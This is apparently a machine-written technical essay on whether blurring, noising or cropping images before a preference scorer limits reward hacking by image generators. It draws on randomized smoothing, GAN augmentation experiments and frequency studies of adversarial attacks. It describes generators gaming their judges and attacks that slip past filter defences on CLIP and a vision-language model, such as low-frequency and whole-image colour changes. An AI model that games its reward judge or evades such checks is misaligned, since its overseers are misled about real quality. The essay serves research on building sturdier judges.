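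Noise with σ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, produces heavy grain, about 64 of the 256 brightness levels. Raising an averaged score from 0.5 to 0.9 then requires a change of size at least 0.25 × (1.28 − 0) = 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 0.32 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.32/√150,528, or about 0.0008, which is roughly a fifth of one grey level. A change of the same size concentrated evenly on 100 values alters each by about 8 levels.

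The derivation doesn't depend on spatial frequency, so a faint tint over the whole picture and a fine pattern of the same L2 size fall under the same limit. This fits the view that the protection doesn't depend on losing detail. In practice, the effects of randomness and loss of detail are hard to separate, because r has to score copies so grainy that much of their fine detail is masked. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise may "drown out" small adversarial changes.

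They also show that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, because the noise cancels in the average. If a score rises steadily with the amount of fine texture, averaging over noise doesn't reduce that reward. This is consistent with the guarantee, because a score that stays between 0 and 1 can't rise steeply if it rises steadily over the whole range of the noise. Smoothing flattens sudden jumps in the score but doesn't remove gradual increases that reward the wrong thing.

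### How far the guarantee reaches

Preference scores don't usually lie between 0 and 1. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) handles any fixed range from a to b by rescaling a score r to (r − a)/(b − a), but a wide range weakens the guarantee. If a preference scorer's values run from −10 to 10, a rise from 0 to 2, which is large under the Bradley–Terry formula, becomes a rise from 0.5 to only 0.6. With the same noise, the guarantee rules out that rise only for input changes smaller than 0.063. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the same bound to a score based on a feature encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and other researchers have applied smoothing to image-quality scorers.

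Heavier noise extends the guarantee in proportion but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right for 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. They also had to train the underlying network on noisy images, because a photograph with this much grain looks very different from an ordinary one. If a developer put the noise in front of an existing scorer, the guarantee would still hold, but the averaged score might be a poor measure of quality.

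Averaging also requires many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to certify a result, which took 110 seconds. For an ordinary prediction, 100 copies were enough, and this took 0.15 seconds. Even with 100 copies per image, a training run like Ban and colleagues' would have to score 115,200 copies at every step.

The most serious limit is that the guarantee covers only very small changes to the image. When σ is 0.25, the bound allows a change of size 1.16 to raise the score from 0.01 to 0.99, and beyond that size the guarantee is practically empty. On a 224 by 224 image, a change of 1.16 is about three quarters of a grey level per value. The smallest alterations that Veerabadran and colleagues showed to people were 2 levels per value, or a size of about 3. The bound therefore restricts nearly invisible tricks but places almost no limit on the larger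 changes that a generator can learn to make in training, such as repainting the whole harbour.

Smoothing can affect those larger changes even without a guarantee. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) altered photographs to maximise a classifier's score for another class, allowing changes with an L2 norm of up to 40. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, that is about 26 grey levels per colour value. The photographs just became grainy when the classifier was an ordinary network, but came to look like the target class when it was smoothed at σ = 0.5.

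When Kaur and colleagues used the smoothed network to synthesise images from a rough random start, the images often lacked overall coherence. One solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. In the experiments on photographs, low noise tended to scatter features of the target class around the picture, while high noise tended to produce a single object. For the fishing boats at dusk, this suggests that a smoothed judge would push a generator towards painting boats rather than adding invisible noise, but perhaps towards painting too many. These findings come from inspecting sample pictures, and the scores were for object classes, not preference.

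### What blur, noise and crops each predict

Each kind of degradation should fail against different tricks. The table gives the expected result for an optimiser that accounts for the degradation, assuming the judge would reward the trick on a sharp image.

| Trick | Fixed blur | Average over noise | Average over shifts and crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern that depends on exact pixel positions | Fails only if the pattern is fine | Fails if the pattern is weak compared with the noise | Mostly fails |
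| Fine texture over the whole picture | Fails | Weaker, but may survive | Works |
| Broad patch, like the stop-sign stickers | Works | Mostly works | Works unless many crops miss it |
| Right objects in the wrong arrangement | Works | Works | Works, and crops may hide the error |

The leftover texture in Crowson and colleagues' pictures and the high-frequency noise that Croce and colleagues saw both fit the second row. The last row matters more for a preference judge than for a classifier. Crowson and colleagues acknowledge that a random crop might cut out an important object, but report that this caused no problems in practice. However, they aimed to match a prompt, and cropping does more harm when judging composition. A judge that sees only one boat and some water can't tell that the harbour has a dozen boats too many. Small shifts avoid this problem because they keep nearly the whole scene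 in view.

The example of the dog that stayed a dog shows that averaging over random alterations can beat using no alteration. It doesn't show that averaging would beat a blur, because Liu and colleagues did not try one. A direct test would optimise the same generator against a judge with a fixed blur and against a judge with random shifts that keep all the detail, then ask people to compare the sharp images. The shifts should give better pictures if randomness is what matters, and the blur should if lost detail is.

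## The case against: a degraded judge is a new target that sees less

Sceptics of degradation argue that r(T(x)) is only another scoring function, with its own highest-scoring images and its own ways to be gamed. It also leaves part of the image unscored, so the policy can neglect or even ruin that part without losing reward.

### Every scorer has a highest-scoring image

A short proof supports the claim that a new scorer doesn't remove the problem. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena and colleagues consider a generator that can give any probability to any image, and that training adjusts only to raise the average score. They prove that the optimal generator produces the same image every time for a given prompt c:

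x* = argmax r(x, c)

Let x* be the image with the highest score. The generator's average score can't exceed the score of x*, and any probability it puts on lower-scoring images pulls the average below that. The optimal generator therefore produces only x*, unless several images tie for the highest score, in which case it can mix them in any proportion.

The proof works for any scoring function, including r(T(x)), so the generator collapses onto an image whose degraded copy scores highest. Random degradation doesn't prevent this, because the average score over random alterations, r̄(x), is also a fixed function of the image. Jena and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why reward dropout, which switches off random parts of the scorer at each call, did not prevent collapse in earlier experiments.

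They call the lemma "inevitability of reward hacking", but it is about lost variety. It would apply even if a scorer matched people's preferences perfectly. A request for fishing boats at dusk would then always produce the one picture people like best. Users might tire of that picture, but this would not be gaming as Kim and Sim define it, because score and preference would have risen together. How easy a judge is to game depends on how good its highest-scoring images are. The lemma doesn't address that, so it doesn't show that all judges are equally easy to game.

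The lemma also assumes training without restraint. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the generator departs from its original version, usually based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The optimum is then a compromise between scoring well and staying close to the original, rather than a single image. But the right penalty weight is hard to guess. When Jena and colleagues trained generators on PickScore, SDXL produced good images with a weight of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

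### A small model with four features

A linear model shows when a filter helps and when it does harm. Suppose that a policy can put effort into four features of the harbour picture:

- coarse quality, such as boats in the right places
- fine quality, such as convincing ropes and ripples
- a coarse exploit, such as a lurid sky
- a fine exploit, such as a glittery texture

People value coarse quality at 1 per unit of effort and fine quality at 0.5, and get nothing from either exploit. The squares of the four efforts must add up to 1, so more effort on one feature leaves less for the others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the same kind of limit in an example.

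The judge multiplies each effort by a weight and adds up the results. The policy gets the highest score by spreading its effort in proportion to those weights. With judge weights w and true weights v, this gives

effort = w / ‖w‖ and true value = (v · w) / ‖w‖

where v · w multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The highest possible true value is about 1.12, which requires a policy that puts no effort into exploits. The filter in the table cuts both fine weights to a tenth and leaves the coarse weights alone.

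| Judge | Weights | Coarse quality | Fine quality | Coarse exploit | Fine exploit | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fine exploit, sharp | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Strong fine exploit, filtered | 1, 0.05, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Weak fine exploit, sharp | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| Weak fine exploit, filtered | 1, 0.05, 0.5, 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

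When the judge heavily over-rewards the glittery texture, the filter raises the true value from 0.53 to 0.90. But effort on the lurid sky also rises, from 0.21 to 0.44. The filter makes the glitter less rewarding without making the sky more rewarding, and the freed effort goes to the coarse features in proportion to their weights, whether or not they add any true value.

When the judge gives the glittery texture a weight of only 0.2, the same filter lowers the true value from 1.01 to 0.92, because most of what the filter removes is now fine quality. The filter breaks even at a weight of about 0.61, slightly more than the judge's weight of 0.5 on fine quality.

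A heavier filter can't do much better. With the strong fine exploit, removing the fine features altogether gives 0.89, and reducing them by the best possible factor, about fourteen, gives 0.90. A judge that ignored the glitter but kept its full weight on fine quality would reach 1.02. Blurring can't produce such a judge if ropes and glitter have the same spatial frequencies.

The same results follow from the angle between the judge's weights and the true weights, since the true value is 1.12 times the cosine of that angle. The filter narrows the angle from 62 to 36 degrees with the strong fine exploit, but widens it from 26 to 35 degrees with the weak one. Such an angle is also central to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers a more general setting where further optimisation begins to do harm once the angle passes a critical threshold. The paper also reports less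 harm when the two rewards are closer together. So some judges are harder to game than others, and a degradation can make a judge harder or easier to game.

The model is deliberately crude. Real scorers aren't linear, their accuracy drops on blurred images, and nobody knows the weights in advance. The coarse exploit might also stop working at some point, because there is a limit to how orange a sky can be. Even so, the model explains how a filter can reduce gaming overall while the policy uses the remaining tricks more.

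### What a policy does where the judge is blind

A blind direction is a change δ to the image that doesn't alter the degraded copy T(x), so T(x + δ) = T(x) and the judge's score can't change. Shrinking a greyscale image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 creates at least 998,400 independent blind directions, one for each pixel lost. A Gaussian blur has directions that are almost blind, because it weakens the finest patterns so much that rounding removes most of what is left.

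In the collapse lemma, Jena and colleagues assume that the score has no flat region at its maximum. A blind direction creates one, because every sharp image with the same degraded copy gets the same score. The lemma then determines the degraded copy but not the fine detail, so the generator gets the same reward whether it paints good ropes or bad ones.

Whether the detail gets worse depends on whether it competes with something the judge rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a system with limited resources and a reward that covers only some of the features people value. They prove that if optimisation converges, every feature outside the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded feature, so optimisation would not have converged.

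The paper's example is a recommendation feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the features can add up to at most 100, and the total value is the sum of the features themselves. Setting each feature to 5 gives the highest total, 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, full optimisation sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

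The example has a parallel in images, but it is less certain that fine and coarse features compete there. A generator that paints better ropes does not clearly produce a worse layout. Where the features do compete, as when stronger contrast makes the boats stand out after blurring but ruins the texture of the water, a judge that sees the blurred image would favour the stronger contrast.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, predict neglect rather than complete abandonment. In their model, a system follows its evaluator's weights only in part, and otherwise follows its designers' real goals. For each aspect of quality they define a distortion index

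D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

where w is the true weight, r is the evaluator's weight and λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the evaluator. An aspect outside the evaluation has r = 0 and D = 1 − λ, the lowest value any aspect can have. Wang and Huang prove that such an aspect never receives more effort than it should, and under fairly general conditions receives less.

If λ = 0.8 and an evaluator weights fine quality correctly, D = 1. Cutting that weight tenfold lowers D to 0.28, and hiding fine quality completely lowers it to 0.2. By this measure, a strong blur that lets some detail through does nearly as much damage as hiding the detail completely. But every aspect in the model has some true value, so the model leaves out worthless exploits like the glittery texture and can't be used to measure the benefit of filtering them out.

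A penalty for departing from the original generator offers better protection. If p₀(x) is the probability that the original generator produces image x, and β is the weight of a KL penalty, the optimal generator produces x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · e^(r(T(x))/β)

Two images with the same degraded copy have the same second factor, so their relative odds are the same as in the original generator. At this optimum, the reward affects which coarse picture is likely, and details such as the ropes and ripples are then filled in with the original generator's odds. That would suit a developer who only wants better composition. In practice the protection is weaker, because a generator uses many of the same internal numbers for layout and texture, so adjusting them for one can disturb the other.

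### Generators trained against a distorted discriminator

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) provide direct evidence of what happens in blind directions. A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator, a judge that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its images as real. Unlike PickScore, which stays fixed while a generator trains on it, the discriminator keeps learning and always has real images for comparison. If generators still go wrong in the discriminator's blind directions, a fixed scorer is unlikely to prevent the same problem.

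In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) tried to stop the discriminator from memorising a small training set by randomly distorting every image it received, real or generated. They compared this to putting "distorting, perhaps even destructive goggles" on the discriminator. The danger is that a distortion may leak into the generator's own pictures.

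In one test, Karras and colleagues rotated images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. When they did this to every image, the discriminator received all four orientations equally often whichever way up the generator made its images, so the generator picked an orientation at random. When they applied the random rotation to fewer than about 85% of images, the generated images were always upright. At 85%, about 36% of real images reach the discriminator upright and 21% in each other orientation, and a generator that made sideways images would produce a different mixture. Between 85% and 100%, the generator sometimes started with the wrong orientation and only partly corrected it. Random colour changes behaved in the same way, and the researchers conclude that distortions are unlikely to leak into the generated images if each affects less than 80% of images.

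They explain that training makes the distorted generated images match the distorted real ones as a collection. If only one collection of undistorted images could produce that match, the distortion doesn't leak into the generator's output. A distortion that turns every image black fails because any generator would produce a perfect match, but one that turns an image black 90% of the time works because the discriminator can still learn what it needs from the other 10%.

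A fixed change that makes different images identical always fails this test. So in principle, a discriminator that receives a black square nine times out of ten protects fine detail better than one that always receives a shrunken copy of the image.

Leaving some images sharp is not an easy fix for a preference scorer, because a fixed scorer, unlike a discriminator, can't learn to give a faint difference as much weight as it needs. If a developer in the linear model filters 80% of images and leaves the rest sharp, the average fine weights rise from 10% to 28% of their original values. With the strong fine exploit, the true value falls from 0.90 to 0.85, because glitter raises the score again, along with the ropes.

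Training can also make a judge miss flaws, even if its inputs aren't degraded during scoring. Karras and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains the discriminator to give the same answer for an image and a slightly shifted copy. The generator began shifting its images because the discriminator no longer penalized this. As a result, the average of 10,000 generated faces was much blurrier than the average of the real faces. A developer who trains a scorer to ignore blur or noise runs a similar risk, even if the scorer later receives sharp images.

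With 2,000 training images, most of the benefit of distortion came from flips, rotations, shifts and other geometric changes. Filtering, noise and cut-outs, the distortions most like deliberate degradation, were not particularly useful. With 140,000 images, every kind of distortion made the results worse. These tests measured how well distortion prevents memorisation, so they are only indirect evidence about gaming.

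### Training and scoring with different inputs

In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared several places to put the distortion. They trained BigGAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, distorting the images with random colour changes, shifts and blanked-out squares. They measured the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better.

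| Where the distortion applies | FID |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, but only while training the discriminator | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, while training both networks | 8.59 |

When only the real images were distorted, the generator copied the distortions, including the blank squares and unnatural colours. The discriminator could detect these distortions but had learned that real images contain them, so this is not an example of a blind direction.

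The worst result came from a discriminator that was trained on distorted images but judged plain ones during the generator's training. It correctly classified more than 90% of distorted images, both real and generated, but identified fewer than 10% of plain generated images as fake, so it gave the generator no useful guidance.

Anyone who tested the judge only on distorted images would have seen accuracy above 90% and taken it as proof of a good judge. A developer should therefore measure a preference scorer's accuracy on exactly the inputs it will receive during training. Zhao and colleagues did not test the opposite mismatch, in which a judge trained on sharp images receives blurred ones. Putting a blur in front of PickScore creates this mismatch, though the result might be milder because PickScore isn't training against the generator at the same time.

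### Filtering the fine detail from a discriminator

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, tested a low-pass filter on CIFAR-10. They suspected that discriminators relied too much on small differences in fine detail, which left the generator with little guidance on the content of the picture. While training both networks, they removed all frequencies beyond a chosen radius from both real and generated images.

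Without the filter, the FID was 20.05. A filter with a radius of 18 lowered it to 18.5, and one with a radius of 12 raised it to 21.29. The radius-18 filter removes about 9% of the frequency components, all of them fine diagonal patterns, while the radius-12 filter removes about 56%. This fits the linear model, in which a filter helps only while it removes more misleading detail than useful detail. On 128 by 128 photographs of celebrities, filtering improved the FID more, from 12.46 to 7.17.

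Li and colleagues also repeated the mistake of filtering only while training the discriminator. At a radius of 12 the FID was 350, so the failure that Zhao and colleagues found isn't specific to shifts and blank squares.

Li and colleagues report that with the mild filter, the high frequencies of the generated images moved closer to those of real images. This is a counterexample to the strongest claims about blind directions, because it shows that a generator doesn't have to get worse at details its judge can't detect. FID can't settle how good the fine detail was, though, because the network that calculates it also loses some high frequencies, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *SSD-GAN*.

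Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary discriminators already lose some fine detail because they repeatedly shrink the image inside the network. They changed the strength of high frequencies in 1,000 real images and found that the output of the discriminator in StyleGAN, a generator known for realistic faces, stayed roughly the same unless the change covered a wide band of frequencies. In a toy example, a standard GAN failed to reproduce a single 16 by 16 checkerboard. When they added a small classifier that receives only the strength of each frequency, the generated images came closer to real ones in fine detail and as measured by FID.

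*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) disputes the explanation. Its experiments used a discriminator to adjust an image's pixels directly, without a generator. On artificial images with strong patterns at both low and high frequencies, the pixels matched both at about the same pace, regardless of how the discriminator shrank its input. Natural photographs seem to cause trouble because their high frequencies are weak. If so, the discriminator can detect high frequencies, but training still puts little pressure on the generator to get such faint detail right.

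Li and colleagues obtained their best CIFAR-10 result, an FID of 15.40, by combining the mild filter on the main discriminator with the extra frequency classifier. The filter alone gave 18.54 and the classifier alone gave 16.73. A judge of coarse content therefore seems to work better when a second judge covers what it misses.

Other developers use blur only at the start of training. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, describes one version of the generator whose discriminator first receives images blurred with σ = 10 pixels. The blur keeps the discriminator from concentrating on high frequencies too early, and fades to nothing over the first 200,000 of the 25 million images in a full run. *Synthesizing Anyone, Anywhere, in Any Pose* (2023) fades the blur out over 4 million images instead.

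A developer could do the same with a preference scorer, getting the harbour's layout right first and its ropes later. But exploits that rely on fine detail would return once the scorer was given sharp images again. A fixed scorer would keep rewarding them because, unlike a discriminator, it can't learn to reject new tricks as they appear.

### When degraded images still determine the whole picture

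*AmbientGAN* (Bora, Price and Dimakis, 2018) gives supporters of degradation a strong reply to the argument from blind directions. It showed that a generator can learn to produce clean images even if its discriminator never receives one. Bora, Price and Dimakis assumed that every available real image was noisy, blurred or partly blank, so they degraded the generated images in the same way and trained the discriminator to tell the two degraded sets apart.

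Nobody can recover a clean photograph exactly from one noisy copy, but a large collection of noisy photographs can be used to estimate statistics of the clean ones. If a pixel's brightness has a variance of 0.10 across the noisy photographs, and the noise is known to contribute 0.04, the variance across the clean photographs must be 0.06. If a generator adds grain of its own, the variance after noise is added will be too high, and the discriminator can learn to detect the excess.

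Bora and colleagues prove that the optimal generator reproduces the clean images exactly, as a collection, if three conditions hold:

1. The developer knows how the degradation works and can apply it to generated images.
2. Only one distribution of clean images could have produced the degraded real ones.
3. The discriminator is optimal, so it picks up any difference between the two degraded collections.

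A Gaussian blur with added Gaussian noise meets the uniqueness condition because it weakens every frequency without removing any completely. Blanking pixels at random also meets it, as long as each pixel has some chance of surviving. Shrinking every image to a fixed smaller size doesn't meet it, because different distributions of sharp images can produce the same small copies.

The results depended heavily on these conditions. The generator still learned to produce good-looking faces from photographs with 95% of the pixels blanked out. In a harder test with handwritten digits, the discriminator received only the sums of brightness along parallel lines, taken at random angles. When the data included the angle, the generated digits had an Inception Score (a measure of recognisability and variety) of 8.12, close to the 8.99 of a GAN trained on complete images. Without the angle, the digits came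 out in various orientations and the score was only 4.18. With faces, the generator produced little more than crude outlines even when the angles were known.

The guarantee can also require far more data than anyone could collect. When the degradation blanks out pixels, the proof relies on the chance that an image survives intact. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 image has a one-half chance of being blanked, that chance is about 1 in 10^236, and the number of images in the bound grows with the inverse square of that chance. The generator learned from far fewer images in practice, so the proof doesn't explain its success.

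A preference scorer usually meets only the first condition. A developer can blur generated images or add noise to them, but the scorer has no degraded real images to compare them with, only weights learned from past votes. It also doesn't keep learning, so if it never learned to tell real ropes from glitter, training the generator further won't change that.

GAN training also has a different goal, which is to make the generated collection match the real one, including its variety. A policy that maximises a score instead keeps moving towards the highest-scoring image, even if the degradation preserves every detail in the statistical sense. The *AmbientGAN* result would protect a preference-trained generator only if a developer added a discriminator and a supply of real images, and the protection would come from comparing the generated and real collections rather than from the blur.

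## Whether exploitable features lie in fine detail

In the linear model of the harbour picture, a filter raised the true value only when the judge heavily over-rewarded an exploit in fine detail. Most of the experimental evidence on whether real networks have that weakness comes from research on adversarial examples. A low-pass filter removes exploits if they lie mostly at high spatial frequencies, but if they lie at all frequencies, it removes only some and an optimiser can search for the rest.

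### How researchers locate an exploit

One method is to fool a network many times and examine the changes that worked. Researchers subtract each original image from its altered version, measure the strength of the difference at every frequency, and average the results. The average shows which frequencies the attack changed most, but not whether it could have succeeded by changing others. An attack that makes whichever changes increase the network's error fastest may miss other changes that would also fool it.

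Researchers can test a band of frequencies by confining the attack to it. At each step, the attacker works out which change to the input would help most, then keeps only the part of that change inside the band. If the attack still succeeds, the network has a weakness in that band.

Researchers can also remove the high or low frequencies from the images themselves before training or testing a network. This measures which frequencies carry information the network can use. It is less direct evidence about attacks, but still relevant, because a network can only be misled by something it responds to.

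### Ordinary networks respond to almost every frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used all of these approaches except the confined attack. One network classified over 30% of ImageNet photographs correctly after an extreme low-pass filter had made them look like globs of colour. Another reached 50% after an extreme high-pass filter had left only detail that people could hardly see. So networks use fine detail that people miss, as supporters of degradation suspect, but they also get more out of coarse colour than people seem to.

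A less extreme low-pass filter kept about 4% of the frequency components, those of up to about 22 cycles across the image, and lowered accuracy only from 76.2% to 70.8%.

Yin and colleagues also examined the changes that fooled networks trained on CIFAR-10. For an ordinary network, the changes were about equally strong at every frequency. Natural images are much weaker at high frequencies, so the changes were more concentrated in fine detail than the images were. An even spread also puts most of the total strength in fairly fine detail, because three quarters of the frequency components in a square image exceed half the maximum frequency in at least one direction.

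Yin and colleagues conclude that removing high frequencies doesn't make a network robust. They added waves of fixed strength to each image, one at a time, covering every frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so they expected that an attacker searching among coarser changes would easily find errors.

By contrast, the changes that fooled an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples) tended towards low frequencies, much as natural images do. Adversarial training had made the network less sensitive to fine changes, and the attack used coarser ones instead.

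Training an ImageNet network behind the milder low-pass filter produced a similar result with ordinary image damage. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 60.0% on photographs with a frosted-glass blur, but fell from 57.2% to 40.3% on photographs with artificial fog and from 44.5% to 34.7% on photographs with altered contrast. Nobody had optimised the fog or the contrast to fool the network, but these drops are still a bad sign for a filtered judge, because a generator can easily change a picture's contrast.

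### Attacks that use only coarse changes

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran the search that Yin and colleagues describe. They attacked a standard ImageNet network with full knowledge of it, but built their changes to the image only from waves below a chosen frequency. The table gives their frequency limits as cycles across a 224-pixel image, and converts their average squared changes into typical changes in brightness, in levels out of 256.

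| Finest wave allowed | Values the attack could set | Success rate | Typical change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 levels |
| 14 cycles | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 levels |
| 7 cycles | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 levels |
| 3.5 cycles | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 levels |

The 14-cycle result weakens the case for degradation. Shrinking an image to 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which people still recognise most scenes, keeps waves of up to 16 cycles, so it would leave these changes mostly intact. A network might respond to them differently in the shrunken image, however.

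Guo and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only whether the network's answer is right or wrong. They defended the network by either compressing its input images with JPEG or reducing them to eight levels per colour. The usual version of the attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version got past both with a typical change of about 8 levels after 30,000 queries, and the attacker didn't need to know which defence was in place.

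Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks work because the changes are coarse or just because the attacker has fewer options to search. They compared attacks restricted to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency components. Of these, the low-frequency attacks worked best throughout, even on an undefended network, although an unrestricted attack did better still on that network.

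Restricting the attack to low-frequency changes helped the attacker against defended networks. Sharma and colleagues protected an adversarially trained network with the pre-processing from each of the four best defences in a 2017 competition. One was a trained denoiser, one smoothed the image, and the other two shifted, resized or otherwise distorted it. Low-frequency changes fooled the defended networks about as often as an undefended one, although the attacker had designed them without the pre-processing. The denoiser, which had won the competition, gave no extra protection.

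This is limited evidence about heavy blur, for two reasons. Many of Sharma and colleagues' comparisons counted waves of up to 64 cycles across the image as low-frequency, and a heavy blur would remove a good part of those. People could also see the low-frequency changes when each colour value was allowed to change by up to 16 levels, although a standing woman was still recognisable as one. Changes of the same maximum size that weren't restricted to low frequencies were imperceptible.

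The advantage of low frequencies disappeared on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when unrestricted, 37.0% when limited to waves of up to about 4 cycles, and 26.5% when limited to waves of up to about 2. Sharma and colleagues think that 32 by 32 images are too small to contain a rich range of frequencies.

### Whether the training images decide the frequency

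Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequency of adversarial examples depends on the dataset, rather than being always high or always low. They sorted changes to images by the 64 wave patterns used in JPEG. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the patterns that most affected the output were fine, high-frequency ones, and adversarial training shifted them towards coarser ones. For networks trained on ImageNet or the smaller TinyImageNet, they were low to middle frequency even without adversarial training. Attacks confined to single patterns showed the same difference between datasets.

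Maiya and colleagues also removed parts of the images during training. When they dropped 90% of the coarsest quarter of the patterns, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping nearly all of the finest quarter made little or no difference on the two larger datasets. The contrast remained when they shrank the ImageNet pictures, so image size alone doesn't seem to explain it.

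This helps explain why early filters looked promising. Maiya and colleagues point out that most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, and that the benefit of blur and JPEG compression is doubtful on larger datasets. When a filter worked, researchers inferred that the exploits had been in the fine detail.

They also object that a blur experiment has no proper control. To show that fine detail is special, one would also have to test removing only the coarse content and find that the attack survives. But coarse content carries much of what identifies the picture, so a network may fail without it even on an unattacked image. This seems a valid criticism of using blur to locate exploits. A confined attack avoids the problem because it leaves the original picture intact. A developer who only wants to know whether a blur protects a particular judge can still learn from a blur experiment, as long as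 the attacker is allowed to adapt to the blur.

They count the coarser half of JPEG's 64 patterns as "low", but shrinking a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels reduces each 8 by 8 block to little more than one pixel. This removes nearly all 64 patterns, including most of the low ones. Guo and colleagues' 14-cycle attack is therefore better evidence against heavy degradation than anything in this comparison of datasets.

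Later work supports the dependence on data but adds other causes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart and relied heavily on middle ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) split images into narrower bands and found large changes in the upper parts of the low bands, which a simple division into low and high would miss. But it measured each change relative to the image's own content in that band, so bands with little content could easily look more affected.

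Whether exploitable features lie in fine detail also depends on the network's design. Maiya and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared these with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They made adversarial images and filtered them to let through increasingly fine detail. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the fine detail returned. Transformers began to fail earlier. With only coarse detail (low frequencies), their accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. The CLIP network inside PickScore is a vision transformer, so results from convolutional networks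 may make a blur look more protective than it would be for such a judge.

### Current vision-language models

The best recent evidence for supporters concerns CLIP itself. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 90% of the strength of the attack gradient, which gives the direction of the most damaging small change, lay in middle and high frequencies. However, a gradient spread evenly across all frequencies would give about the same figure if the paper's cutoff for low frequencies was close to the 40-cycle radius of the filter in its own defence. A circle of that radius contains only about 10% of the frequency components of a 224-pixel image.

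Their comparison of how large the changes had to be is more persuasive. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed changes of up to 16 levels to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did with 2, and the larger changes left obvious wavy marks.

Nie and colleagues also tested a plain low-pass filter on 16 datasets. Attacks designed against CLIP without the filter, with changes of at most 1 level, reduced its average accuracy from 63.6% to about 1%. The filter raised accuracy on the attacked images to 34.5%, but lowered it to 56.7% on clean ones. With a stronger attack and changes of up to 4 levels, accuracy with the filter was 30.8% on datasets of general objects and only 6.9% on datasets of scenes. The filter had lowered accuracy on clean scenes only slightly, from 40.3% to 37.0%, so the network could still recognise their coarse content even though the attack could mislead it, as with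 the stickers on the blurred stop signs.

Their full defence does much better. Like feature squeezing, it flags an image if CLIP's response changes too much after filtering, then adjusts the image to undo the attack. But it failed against an attack that altered the colours of the whole picture: CLIP's accuracy was 3.7% with the defence and 2.2% without it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that such changes survive the filter and corrupt the coarse copy that the defence relies on. A generator that learns to give every harbour a lurid sky would be making much the same kind of change.

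By contrast, an attack on a full vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, worked about equally well at low and high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions, with changes of up to 8 levels. The attack succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies, 82% when restricted to high frequencies and 81% without restriction.

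This doesn't necessarily contradict the large difference in how much change was needed to attack CLIP. Wani and colleagues report only one attack size, at which every version succeeded almost as often as the unrestricted attack. Smaller changes might have revealed an advantage for high frequencies. Their result does show that low frequencies offer plenty of ways to change this model's answers once the attacker can make changes of 8 levels.

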